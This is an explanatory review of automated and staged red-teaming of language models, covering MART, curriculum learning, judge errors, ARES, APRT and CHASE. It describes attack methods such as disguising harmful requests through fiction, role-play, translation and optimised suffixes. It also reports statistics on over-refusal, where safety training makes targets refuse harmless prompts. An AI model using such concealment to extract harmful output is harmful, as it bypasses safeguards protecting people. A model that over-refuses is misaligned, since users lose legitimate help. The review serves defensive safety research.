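# Staged escalation in automated red-teaming of language models

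## What staged red-teaming is and how it differs from repeated rounds

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find prompts that make it misbehave, so that its developers can fix the faults before someone else finds them. People have done much of this work by hand. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that red-teaming Llama 2-Chat, a chat model from Meta, involved over 350 people and 14 batches of attack prompts, gathered over several months. In automated red-teaming, a second language model writes the attack prompts. Many pipelines then use the failures it finds to train the first model.

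In staged red-teaming, developers decide in advance that the attacks will get harder or broader from one stage to the next. The simpler alternative is to repeat the same procedure with no planned change, which is more effective than it may sound.

### One round, step by step

In an invented example, a publisher runs a chatbot that discusses its crime novels but must never reveal the murderer. The chatbot is the *target* (also called the victim or defender). A second model, the *attacker*, writes 100 prompts meant to get the murderer's name, some of them direct questions and others requests for a summary of the last chapter. A *judge*, usually a classifier or a third language model, reads each answer and decides whether it reveals the murderer. If the judge finds that 30 of the 100 answers do, the *attack success rate* is 30%.

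The publisher then pairs attack prompts with good answers, ones that keep the secret and still say something useful about the book, and trains the chatbot further on those pairs. This training is called *safety fine-tuning*. The publisher may also update the attacker to favor the kinds of prompts that worked. A *round* is one pass of attacking and updating. A *stage* is one or more rounds at a set level of difficulty or breadth, after which the level goes up.

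The measured success rate depends on the judge. If the judge misses answers that identify the murderer by his profession, the rate comes out too low and the attacker gets no credit for attacks that worked. Most pipelines keep the judge fixed during training, though *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains it alongside the attacker and the target. Papers also count successes differently. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts the harmful objectives for which the target produced a harmful response. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of single attack prompts that work and the share of test cases where at least one of ten prompts works, and the second figure can be much higher for the same attacker. A chatbot that refused to discuss crime novels at all would bring the success rate down to zero, so a low rate means little until someone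 has checked for this fault, called *over-refusal*.

### Repeated rounds: the case of MART

MART (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming) is an early and clear example of repeated rounds, and *ReSI* (2026) still uses it to explain this kind of training. Ge and colleagues started both the attacker and the target from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had fine-tuned on a few thousand ordinary instructions, so the target began with very little safety training. They also wrote about 2,400 attack prompts by hand, each with a topic and a style, and used 1,700 of them to teach the attacker to answer one attack prompt with another of the same kind.

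Each round then goes like this:

1. The attacker receives the prompts that succeeded last time and writes new ones similar to them.
2. The target answers the new prompts.
3. Two reward models, which are models trained to imitate human ratings, score each answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.
4. If the safety score falls below a threshold, the prompt counts as a success. It joins the attacker's training data, paired with the older prompt that inspired it.
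5. If an answer scores high on both safety and helpfulness, it joins the target's training data, paired with the prompt that drew it out.
6. Both models train on their new data, and the next round starts.

In steps 4 and 5, a prompt that gets an unsafe answer is used to train the attacker, while the target trains on answers it already got right. In the middle rounds, which used one answer per prompt, the target therefore trained on prompts similar to the attacks that had just succeeded, but not on those attacks themselves. In the first and last rounds, a successful attack could still be paired with a safe answer, because Ge and colleagues also collected answers given with a safety instruction in front of the prompt in the first round and drew several answers per prompt in the last.

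The table gives the share of answers that the safety reward model scored as unsafe, from Ge and colleagues.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back prompts written by the team's annotators | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public set of harmful prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's own new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

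The main result, in the first row, is a reduction of 84.7%. But the reward model used to measure it had also picked the training data, so the target could well have learned to produce answers that this particular model scores highly. Ge and colleagues recognized this problem and had people rate the answers as well. By the human ratings, the unsafe share on the same prompts fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of a little over half, which is the safer figure to quote. Helpfulness fell by 3 to 4% between the first and fourth rounds on the team's own test and hardly changed on a public one.

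More than half of the improvement in the first row came in round 1, and round 4 added about one percentage point. Ge and colleagues stopped there because the attacker now succeeded only about one time in ten, which made it hard to collect enough training data for another round. They suggested adding other attack methods or human red-teamers to get further. When the rounds ended, people still found fault with 8% of the target's answers to the held-back prompts.

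### What a curriculum is

The idea that a learner should meet easy material first is much older than language models. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave it a definition that machine learning still uses. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples that the learner must handle in the end. At each point λ of training, running from 0 to 1, every example z has a weight Wλ(z) between 0 and 1, and the learner draws its examples from

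Qλ(z) ∝ Wλ(z)P(z).

The sequence counts as a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls as λ grows and the entropy of Qλ, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, keeps rising. At λ = 1, all the weights equal 1 and the learner trains on P itself. A curriculum in this sense therefore gets broader and never drops the early material. The formal conditions do not include difficulty, so someone has to decide which examples are easy.

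In an experiment that bears directly on red-teaming, Bengio and colleagues trained a small neural network to sort pictures into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The curriculum network trained first on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes. It did best when half of the training time went to the easy pictures. But it had trained on two sets of pictures and the ordinary network on only one, so the extra pictures might have explained the gain. To check this, they trained another network on both sets mixed together. Its test error was still significantly higher than the curriculum network's, which makes the order the likelier cause. They cautioned that some curricula may be useless for some tasks.

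### What a pipeline can escalate, and who learns from it

MART raises none of its settings on purpose, but a staged pipeline can raise four. The first is the attack strategy, especially *concealment*, which means rewording a harmful request so that its purpose is harder to recognise. *Automated Progressive Red Teaming* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to do this better from round to round. The second is the range of harms, which grows when the publisher moves on from spoilers to customers' addresses. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) pushes its attacker across categories of harm in this way. The third is the strength of the opponent. Yin and colleagues, who study malicious instructions planted in the web pages and files that an AI agent reads, set one attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust models. The fourth is the difficulty of the target's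 own training data, which *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) orders from easy to hard while leaving the attacks unchanged.

All four go by names like "progressive" or "curriculum", but they differ greatly in which model learns. Jiang and colleagues retrain only the concealing model and leave the target unchanged. Yin and colleagues change the target at each stage, but only by swapping in another model. Kumar and colleagues train a target with no attacker in the loop. Yun and colleagues update both the attacker and the target. They fine-tune the target at intervals, restart the attacker from scratch each time, and train the final target on everything the successive attackers found.

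A stronger attacker does not by itself make the target more robust. The target still needs safety fine-tuning, which can bring little improvement if the attacks are of the wrong kind. Ge and colleagues tried replacing their attacker with GCG, a search procedure that appends an optimised string of odd-looking text to a request. In the first round, GCG drew more harmful answers than any other method they tried. After one round of safety fine-tuning, it became less effective, and the target's gain on ordinary human-written prompts was, in their word, "mediocre". The target could learn to recognise the odd text without getting much better at handling other attacks. An untrained attacker that worked from a few examples had the lowest success rate and brought almost no gain in safety.

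Attacks need to be varied as well as strong. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and a target in alternation and got highly effective attacks, but the attacker drifted towards a narrow set of them, which they warn may leave the target exposed to other kinds. An attacker's success rate is therefore evidence about the attacker, and the target has to be tested on *held-out attacks*, which use methods or seek kinds of harm that were absent from the target's training.

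### Two ways that staging could help the target

The pictures in the shape experiment all existed before training began, so the experiment tested only the effect of their order. Attack prompts must be found before a target can be trained on them. Staging could therefore make a target more robust by changing which attacks are found, as well as the order in which the target trains on them.

The *discovery effect* is the gain from finding attacks that would be missed without staging. In the publisher's case, an attacker that has worked its way up might try a line of questioning that one limited to blunt requests never would. The *ordering effect* is the gain from training the target on the same data in a better order. For the publisher, this would mean that all the attack prompts have already been collected, and the chatbot ends up safer because it trains on the blunt ones first.

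To test for an ordering effect, researchers can hold the data and the amount of training fixed and vary the order. Kumar and colleagues come close to this. They train all of their methods on the same data for nearly the same number of steps, though some of the methods change more than the order. A test for a discovery effect should give each attacker the same number of attempts, then train the targets in the same way on whatever each attacker found. Yun and colleagues meet the first condition for the attackers they train by reinforcement learning, giving each the same number of scored attempts.

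The distinction matters in practice. If staging works through discovery, a developer can collect the attacks once and share them with another team to train on in any order, but the collection alone is not enough if staging works through ordering. The two are easy to confuse when the attacker follows a curriculum. Facing increasingly strong opponents gives the attacker a good training order, but if a target later trains on the resulting attacks, the target's gain still counts as discovery.

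### Escalation without a plan

Repeated rounds are harder to distinguish from staged red-teaming than they look, because they can escalate without anyone setting a difficulty level. Suppose the publisher's chatbot has learned to handle people who ask outright for the murderer's name. Those prompts no longer work, so an attacker that learns from its successes has only less obvious ones to learn from. After the next round of fine-tuning, the remaining successes will be less obvious still.

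Yun and colleagues build their method on this mechanism. Each bout of safety fine-tuning lowers the reward for the kinds of attack already found, so the attacker moves from easy finds to harder ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure in training at OpenAI, where a more robust defender forces the attacker to find new attacks, which become harder training data for the defender. MART may show the same effect. Between rounds 1 and 2, the target's failure rate on human-written prompts fell by a third, while the attacker's success rate rose slightly, from 29.7% to 31.9%. This is limited evidence, but the attacker at least kept pace with the target for one round.

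The pressure works only if the attacker can respond to it. MART's attacker writes variations on the previous round's successes, and the procedure doesn't direct it to new topics. In the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attacks became less varied even though the target kept changing. Against the strongest models that Yin and colleagues tested, an untrained attacker never succeeded. With no successes to learn from, it could have repeated rounds indefinitely without improving.

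Repeated rounds already escalate to some degree, so a planned pipeline has to outperform them to show that the plan helps. Comparing a target trained in stages with an untrained one shows very little about the plan's effect. A more useful comparison gives repeated rounds the same number of attempts and the same amount of training as the planned pipeline.

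## Measuring how hard an attack is and whether it succeeded

To make attacks harder at each stage, developers need a way to tell hard attacks from easy ones. The obvious measure is how often an attack works, but this depends on the judge that decides whether each attempt succeeded, and judges make more mistakes on the kinds of attack that later stages produce.

### Four ways to score difficulty

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. A developer can send a prompt to the target ten times and score it by the share of attempts that succeed, p, where a low p means a hard prompt. When training their concealing model, Jiang and colleagues use a count of this kind to pick out requests that rarely succeed.

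Scoring 1,000 prompts this way takes 10,000 answers and 10,000 judgements, and the result is still rough for hard prompts. A prompt that works 5% of the time fails all ten attempts in about 60% of cases, and then looks the same as one that never works. A prompt's success rate also depends on the target's settings. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled answers from Llama 2 chat models at different levels of randomness. The average success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest levels, but many prompts became less likely to work, while others that had almost never worked began to work occasionally.

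Another option is to count the queries needed for a first success. This is cheap for easy prompts, because the developer can stop early, but hard prompts can run up a large bill before anyone gives up on them. If the attempts are independent, the count averages 1/p, though a single count is very noisy. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that an attack that works on 1% of attempts (p = 1%) has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, so it can look strong because it was tried many times. They gave Llama 2 50 undisguised harmful requests, 100 times each, and half of the requests produced at least one answer that a language model acting as judge counted as harmful. None had worked in their main benchmark, which made one attempt per request. If an attacker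 rewrites its prompt between attempts, the number of attempts reflects both the attacker's skill and the difficulty of the request.

People can also rate how hard an attack is, or at least judge whether an answer was harmful, but this is slow and expensive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 2,370 answers labeled by its own team and another 4,272 labeled through a commercial service. People also disagree about borderline answers, and their sense of how well a prompt hides its purpose may be a poor guide to how a model will respond. For example, most English speakers can't read a request in Zulu, but the target model may understand it.

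The simplest method is to give each type of attack a fixed difficulty label, such as easy for direct requests and hard for role-play. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight types against three models, and their results suggest that labels set for one model may not apply to another. According to the same language-model judge, a persuasion attack worked for all 50 requests against Vicuna, but for only 22% against Llama 2 and 36% against Qwen3. The ranking of attacks changed even against a single model. On Vicuna, repeated rewriting first succeeded on 64% of requests and a science-fiction framing on 32%. When they allowed the science-fiction attack five answers instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, rewriting fell to 16% and science fiction rose to 66%.

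Kumar and colleagues sort their target's training data by a different score again, the preference alignment margin.

### When a score goes out of date

Suppose a reader asks the publisher's chatbot to write the detective's closing speech, and the answer reveals the murderer in 8 of 10 samples. After the publisher fine-tunes the chatbot, the same prompt works in 0 of 10 samples, so the prompt has gone from easy to hard.

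The success rate is therefore better written as p(x; T, J), where x is the prompt, T is the target with its settings, and J is the judge. A stored score stays valid while T and J stay the same. Jiang and colleagues leave their target unchanged, so only new prompts need scoring in each round. In a pipeline that fine-tunes the target, every update makes all the scores out of date, even those of prompts that were not in the training data, because the target may have learned to handle similar ones. Changing the system prompt, the level of randomness, or the target itself has the same effect, which is one reason to run a short test before a stage begins. If only the judge changes, the developer can run the new judge on the saved answers without querying the target again.

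A pipeline that only needs to rank prompts by difficulty could skip the rescoring if fine-tuning made every prompt harder by a similar amount, but this seems unlikely. In the experiments of Ge and colleagues, one round of fine-tuning weakened attacks with odd-looking text but did much less against ordinary human-written ones. A reasonable compromise is to rescore a random sample of old prompts after each update, and rescore all of them if the sample's scores have changed. Ten attempts per prompt are enough to detect a fall from 8 successes to 0, but a fall from 8 to 5 could easily be luck. A prompt that still works a quarter of the time will fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time, so a developer who discards every prompt with a score of zero will sometimes throw away a working attack.

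### How judges go wrong

The crudest judge searches the answer for refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with their language-model judge, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was. For attacks translated into little-used languages, the phrase search gave a success rate of 96.0% and the language model gave 2.7% on the same benchmark. When they read Vicuna's final answers, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

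Vague answers cause a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues told their human raters to count an attack as a failure if the target answered a request for malicious code with general remarks and no code. They also proposed an automatic measure, the attack effectiveness rate, which counts an attack as successful only if one reward model scores the answer as unsafe and another scores it as helpful. When they attacked GPT-4o with GCG, the search procedure that appends odd-looking text, the conventional success rate was 38.8%, while the new measure gave 0.6% and the human raters 1%. The measure was less accurate elsewhere, giving 25% for their own attacks on Claude 3.5 when the human raters gave 39%.

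The judges discussed so far have mostly overcounted successful attacks, but concealment can also lead judges to miss them. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same 900 answers to eight language models and asked each to label them as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labeled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The lowest figures came from small judges, which tended to label harmful answers as evasive. On another set of 900 answers, Llama-3.1-8B labeled none as compliance but still agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of them, because most were plain refusals that any judge could recognize.

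The errors were worst for attacks that framed the request as fiction or put it in the past tense. Across both sets, the reference judge found 41 compliant answers to the fictional prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B labeled none of them as compliant. The written instructions defined evasion partly as deflecting into fiction or an educational overview. Bin Safi suggests that small judges respond to an answer's form rather than its content, but this has not been tested directly. Even the reference judge probably undercounted compliance. It labeled about 15 to 17% of the human-labeled answers as compliant, while people labeled 27 to 28% of them as compliant.

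This is a problem for a pipeline that escalates concealment. An attacker could learn to wrap its requests in fiction and succeed more often, yet get a lower success rate from a small judge. The target would then appear to have become safer. Printing how often the judge used each label is an easy check for the most extreme cases. A judge that labels 180 answers evasive and none compliant needs a closer look.

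*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst figures. The study attacked four models, had people label the answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and then tested four other judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 answers. Their accuracy was close to chance. For one of these judges, on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of ranking a harmful answer above a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance. But the test included only answers that the first judge had flagged, which removed the obvious refusals. The result therefore applies to the difficult cases that remained and doesn't measure the accuracy of judges in general. The design also can't reveal harmful answers that the first judge missed.

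Judges do better on a more ordinary mix of answers. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, compared a judge's verdicts with people's on 500 answers and found 90.8% agreement. Of the 46 disagreements, 43 were harmless answers that the judge had flagged, in which the target refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. A developer may well want the target to answer this way, so safety fine-tuning could improve a target while making the judge's errors more common.

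Using several judges is sensible but doesn't remove the problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that judges' verdicts on individual answers were only moderately correlated. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge in the same study made far fewer of these errors but agreed with people less often overall. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found kinds of request on which judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

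Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models tend to get less accurate at assessing both safety and helpfulness as attack prompts become more sophisticated, but they don't quantify the decline. It matters because the pipeline uses these reward models to select the concealing model's training data. The labels are likely to be worst in the late rounds, when the pipeline is supposed to find its hardest attacks.

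### Why judge error matters more as the target improves

Even if the judge's accuracy never changes, its errors do more damage later on. Let α be the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of true successes that the judge flags and FPR is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. Take 1,000 attempts and a judge that catches 90% of true successes and wrongly flags 3% of failures.

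| True success rate | True successes flagged | Failures flagged | Measured rate | Share of flagged cases that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 21 | 29.1% | 7% |
| 10% | 90 | 27 | 11.7% | 23% |
| 2% | 18 | 29 | 4.7% | 62% |
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 3.0% | 100% |

This judge works well when 30% of attacks succeed, but when only 2% do, most of the attacks it flags as successful are failures. An attacker that learns from flagged cases would then train mainly on failures and be rewarded for whatever causes the judge to err. Further safety fine-tuning would mostly change answers that had nothing wrong with them. The measured success rate can't fall below 3% however safe the target becomes, so a developer might run several more rounds to fix a problem that no longer exists.

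A developer can recover the true rate from the measured one by subtracting FPR and dividing by TPR − FPR. For the 2% row, this gives the right answer if the developer knows FPR is exactly 3%. If the developer believes it is 4%, the estimate drops to 0.9%. Correcting a low success rate therefore requires measuring the judge's FPR very precisely, which in practice means having people label many harmless answers.

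Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. If the target responds safely to a request all ten times, the judge in this example has a 26% chance of flagging at least one of the answers, assuming that its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a case of this with best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, up to 10,000 in that study. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for false positives.

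The judge's error rates can also differ between targets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it overcounts successes for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Fine-tuning a target may change the style of its answers, and the judge's error rates may change as a result. It is safest to check the judge against fresh human labels at each stage, on answers that it passed as well as answers that it flagged.

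### ARES: repairing the reward model first

Many developers train their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the language model (the policy) learns to get high scores from a reward model. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, training on more attacks could reinforce the behavior it was meant to remove. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues try to repair the reward model before they use it to train the target.

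The attacker is an 8-billion-parameter model without the usual safeguards. It builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. For the publisher's chatbot, these might be the last chapter, a film student, a plot diagram and an appeal to coursework. The attacker also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. The target then writes its own answer, which a judge scores from 0 (safe) to 5, and the reward model is tested on whether it scores harmful answers too highly. Sometimes only the target or only the reward model fails. The worst case is when both fail, because then nothing in the training process would discourage the harmful answer.

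After 500 rounds of uniform sampling, the pipeline gives more weight to the ingredients that exposed failures and to others in the same category. It stops at 4,000 failures or 15,000 attempts. The repair then has two steps:

1. The reward model trains on the cases that fooled it, along with general data on helpfulness and a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.
2. The target trains by reinforcement learning on the prompts that made it misbehave, along with the same two kinds of general data, and the repaired reward model supplies the scores.

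Liang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. StrongREJECT and HarmBench are public sets of harmful requests, and XSTest, in the last row, contains harmless ones.

| Test | Before safety training | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| HarmBench, safe answers | 75% | 88% | 95% |
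| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |

The general safety data consisted of about 10,800 preference pairs, so ARES did better with less than half as many examples. The reward model also improved. Its accuracy on one difficult set of adversarial prompts rose from 78.7% to 94.8%.

It is less certain how much of the target's gain came from repairing the reward model. When Liang and colleagues trained only the target, using 3,000 of their attacks and the original reward model, it scored 86% on HarmBench. With the full repair, it reached 91% on 2,000 samples, which suggests that repairing the reward model made a real difference. But their ablations do not include a run with the two steps in reverse order, so the case for repairing the reward model first rests mainly on the argument that a faulty reward would mislead the target.

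When they attacked the repaired system, the share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The attacker used the same kinds of ingredients as before, so this tests attacks similar to those in training. The public benchmarks are better evidence of general robustness. The base-rate problem also applies to the 4.3%. Three security researchers checked 100 answers from the first search and agreed with the judge on every answer it had passed and 96% of those it had flagged.

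If around 64 answers in 100 are flagged and 4% of those flags are wrong, the judge has flagged two or three of fewer than 40 safe answers, or roughly 6 to 7%. If it made mistakes at that rate on the repaired target, it would flag more than 4.3% of the answers even if all of them were safe. This calculation is approximate, because the sample was small and the discovery rate may include failures of the reward model alone. The judge may also have been more accurate the second time. Liang and colleagues describe the remaining failures as ambiguous cases where the line between help and harm is subjective, which would fit either a few subtle attacks or a good number of false alarms.

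### When refusal looks like robustness

ARES counts an answer as safe only if the judge scores it 0, and the judge's instructions reserve that score for a complete refusal. Over-refusal can therefore only improve a model's results on StrongREJECT and HarmBench. To detect over-refusal, developers need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process.

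XSTest has 250 safe prompts of this kind, and it revealed a clear case of over-refusal in the ARES experiments. When Liang and colleagues left out the training data meant to prevent over-refusal, the StrongREJECT score rose from 97% to 99%, the best result in that comparison. But the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused also rose, from 10% to 19%, so judging by the attack results alone would have meant choosing the worse model.

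Training on concealed attacks may be particularly likely to make a target refuse harmless requests, since the attacks' wording resembles that of legitimate requests. Liang and colleagues rebuilt three other red-teaming methods and trained the same target on 3,000 attacks from each. The target trained on attacks from Jiang and colleagues' method refused 19% of the harmless prompts, compared with 13% and 16% for the other two and 9% for ARES. However, a competing team reimplemented the method, and nobody has shown that concealment caused the higher refusal rate. Still, a target that learns to refuse anything with a suspicious framing could easily refuse harmless prompts too.

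Training can change the trade-off between safety and refusing harmless prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes training models on answers that explain why a request is a problem but leave out the explicit refusal. The models refused fewer harmless prompts, and tests on four sets of harmful and jailbreak-style requests showed no consistent loss of safety across four model families.

Small differences on XSTest call for some caution because they can come from only a few prompts. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) reports that a safety method raised false refusals from 14.8% to 16.4%, a difference of four prompts out of 250. Newer test sets cover more situations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces one with 580 prompts (340 safe and 240 unsafe) of 12 types, and another that tests conversations over several turns. The paper also counts partial refusals, which a yes-or-no measure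 can hide.

A weak model can also look robust because it is unable to give a useful harmful answer. *LJ-Bench* (2026) checks for this in Gemma-2B by counting refusals separately. The model refused 62.9% to 92.4% of the time, depending on the attack, but could produce detailed instructions when an attack got through. Its low harm scores therefore came mainly from refusing.

In a staged pipeline, the harmless prompts should change along with the attacks. XSTest relies largely on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, so it may not detect that a target has started refusing harmless requests about fiction or coursework. If the publisher's latest stage added attacks from people posing as film students, the next test should include real film students who want help with an essay and aren't trying to learn the murderer's name.

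## Making attacks better concealed from stage to stage

A developer can invent disguises like the film student by hand or train a model to write them, as Jiang and colleagues do in Automated Progressive Red Teaming (APRT). They wanted to avoid two weaknesses they saw in MART. Its target had little safety training, and its attacker learned from every successful prompt, including the easy ones.

### One round of APRT

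APRT divides the attacker's work between two models, both fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B. The *expanding model* writes new harmful requests. It learned this from 10,000 pairs of prompts that share much of their wording but differ in meaning, and it doesn't change after that. For the publisher's chatbot, it might turn "Who killed the colonel?" into "Who knew the colonel's killer?" The *hiding model* disguises the requests. It started with only 300 training pairs, each with a plain request and a disguised version. People wrote the disguises and kept the ones that worked on GPT-4o-mini.

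Jiang and colleagues also collected 8,881 harmful prompts from public sets, covering 14 kinds of harm. Each round then goes like this:

1. The expanding model writes new requests based on the 8,881 prompts.
2. A filter removes requests that are worded too much like the originals, and checks how the target answers the rest.
3. The hiding model writes several disguised versions of each remaining request.
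4. The target answers the disguised versions.
5. Two reward models score each answer. As in the attack effectiveness rate, a disguise succeeds if the answer is both unsafe and helpful.
6. The pipeline picks out requests for which only a few disguises succeeded, and keeps those disguises.
7. The hiding model trains on the new pairs together with those from earlier rounds.

In step 5, the reward models compare the answer with the original request, not the disguised one. If a supposed film student gets a useful lecture on plot structure that never names the murderer, the answer should score low on helpfulness and the attack should fail. Step 6 is the main difference from MART. Suppose nine out of ten disguises work for one request and two out of ten work for another. MART's rule would keep all eleven, so most of the training data would come from the easy request, while APRT would keep only the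 two that worked for the harder request.

Training ends when the attack effectiveness rate keeps falling from round to round, but Jiang and colleagues don't say for how many rounds it must fall. They measured the rate after each round on the same 520 test prompts they used for their final results. If they also used those measurements to decide when to stop, the final figures are probably a little too high.

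The disguises in this loop get better only because the hiding model learns. The original prompts, the expanding model, the selection rule and the target all stay the same, and no schedule raises the difficulty. Despite its name, APRT is closer to repeated rounds with a preference for hard cases than to a planned sequence of stages.

### Two incompatible descriptions of the filter

Jiang and colleagues' descriptions of step 2 contradict each other. According to their main text, the filter removes requests that the target doesn't refuse. This would leave the requests that don't work when asked plainly and so need a disguise. Their Algorithm 2 does the opposite, keeping a request only if the target has already given it an unsafe and helpful answer.

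The algorithm could contain a slip, but other parts of the paper are consistent with it. APRT uses the same test in step 5 to decide whether a disguise has succeeded, and a comment in the main algorithm describes the filter as removing "safe or similar prompts". Another passage describes the surviving requests as ones that succeed once the hiding model has disguised them, although the hiding model receives them only after filtering.

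The difference would matter a lot in training. Under Algorithm 2, the hiding model trains on requests that already worked without a disguise, so a success may show only that the disguise didn't stop the request from working. If the target refused most plain requests, few would get through the filter. Under the main text's version, a success is much better evidence that the disguise helped. Jiang and colleagues have published their code, and anyone reproducing the method should check which version it uses.

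### Results against the models of 2024

For the final test, Jiang and colleagues used AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. They compared APRT with GCG, AutoDAN and ReNeLLM. AutoDAN evolves readable attack prompts with a genetic algorithm, and ReNeLLM uses language models to rewrite a request and place it inside another task. The table gives the percentage of attacks that human raters judged successful.

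| Method | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 57 | 27 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 67 | 29 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| ReNeLLM | – | 16 | – | 35 | 4 |
| APRT | 70 | 51 | 54 | 50 | 39 |

The two smaller Llama models and Vicuna had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all five targets date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't indicate how well the method would work on current models. APRT had a large lead on the better-defended models and almost none on Vicuna, which was easy to attack anyway. The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 came from prompts that had already worked on Llama 3, so the disguises also worked on models other than the one they were developed on.

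The choice of training target still mattered. By the automatic measure, a hiding model trained against Vicuna succeeded on 33.5% of the test prompts for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude 3.5. Training against Llama 3 raised these figures to 46% and 25%. But the Llama 3 version succeeded on only 36.9% for Llama 2, compared with 49.2% for a version trained against Llama 2 itself. Some of what the hiding model learned was therefore specific to its target.

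### Did the progression help?

The number of useful rounds also depended on the target. The attack effectiveness rate leveled off after one round against Llama 2, but only after several against Llama 3. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's weaknesses were concentrated in a small area and Llama 3's were more varied. This is plausible, though they infer it from the training curves and don't test it separately. The Llama 2 result gives little support to the idea that attackers need a long progression.

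In one of two ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a method), Jiang and colleagues removed the expanding model, and the attacks became less effective. This suggests that a wider range of requests helps, but it is little evidence about whether multiple rounds help, because a developer could generate all the extra requests before training starts.

The other ablation replaced APRT's selection of hard cases with MART's rule of accepting any successful attack. With the same cap on new training pairs, selecting hard cases gave better results. This is the most convincing evidence for any single part of APRT. It supports training an attacker on hard examples, which again doesn't require a particular number of rounds.

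The evidence for progressive training itself is the rising success curve and maps of the prompts before training and after four rounds. The maps place prompts with similar meanings close together and color them by whether they worked. Jiang and colleagues point out that the expanding model's successful requests were more numerous and varied after training. Since the expanding model never changes, the improvement presumably comes from better disguises. Jiang and colleagues also interpret clusters among the successful disguises as a sign that the hiding model had found the target's weak spots, but an attacker that had settled on a few disguises would produce clusters too.

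The curve would likely rise even if splitting the training into rounds had no benefit of its own, because each round adds more data and more training. One could separate these effects by having the first version of the hiding model write as many disguises as all the rounds produced together, then training it once on the same number of successful pairs. Jiang and colleagues don't report such a run.

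Because the target never changes, APRT's results measure only the strength of the attacks. An earlier version of the paper, titled *DART* (2024), trained both the attacker and the target in each round. In a human evaluation on Anthropic's set of harmful prompts, the target's rate of unsafe answers fell by a little over half. But the evaluation compared the target only with its version before this training, and DART's attacker used a different procedure, so the result shouldn't count as evidence for APRT.

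### CHASE: training the attacker and the target together

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains a rewriting attacker and then uses its successes to train the target. The attacker is Hermes 4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and the target is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacker receives instructions to rewrite a request while preserving the intent, but no examples of attacks, so it has to find out for itself what gets past the target.

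Ge and colleagues had left reinforcement learning for future work on MART, and CHASE uses a form of it called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes eight versions of each request, and GRPO makes it more likely to produce versions like those that scored above the group's average. The reward is

R = S × I, where S = (1 − r)(s + c)/2.

If the target refuses, r is 1 and the reward is zero. Otherwise r is 0, and S is the average of how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is. I is a judge's score for how fully the answer meets the original request. All these scores run from 0 to 1.

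Multiplying the two parts is meant to stop the attacker from changing the subject. Suppose the attacker asks the publisher's chatbot for a history of the crime novel and gets a detailed answer, with S = 0.9 and I = 0.1. Averaging the two would give a reward of 0.5 even though the attacker learned nothing about the murderer, while multiplying them gives only 0.09. The reasoning is sound, but the ablations don't include a run with an additive reward, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

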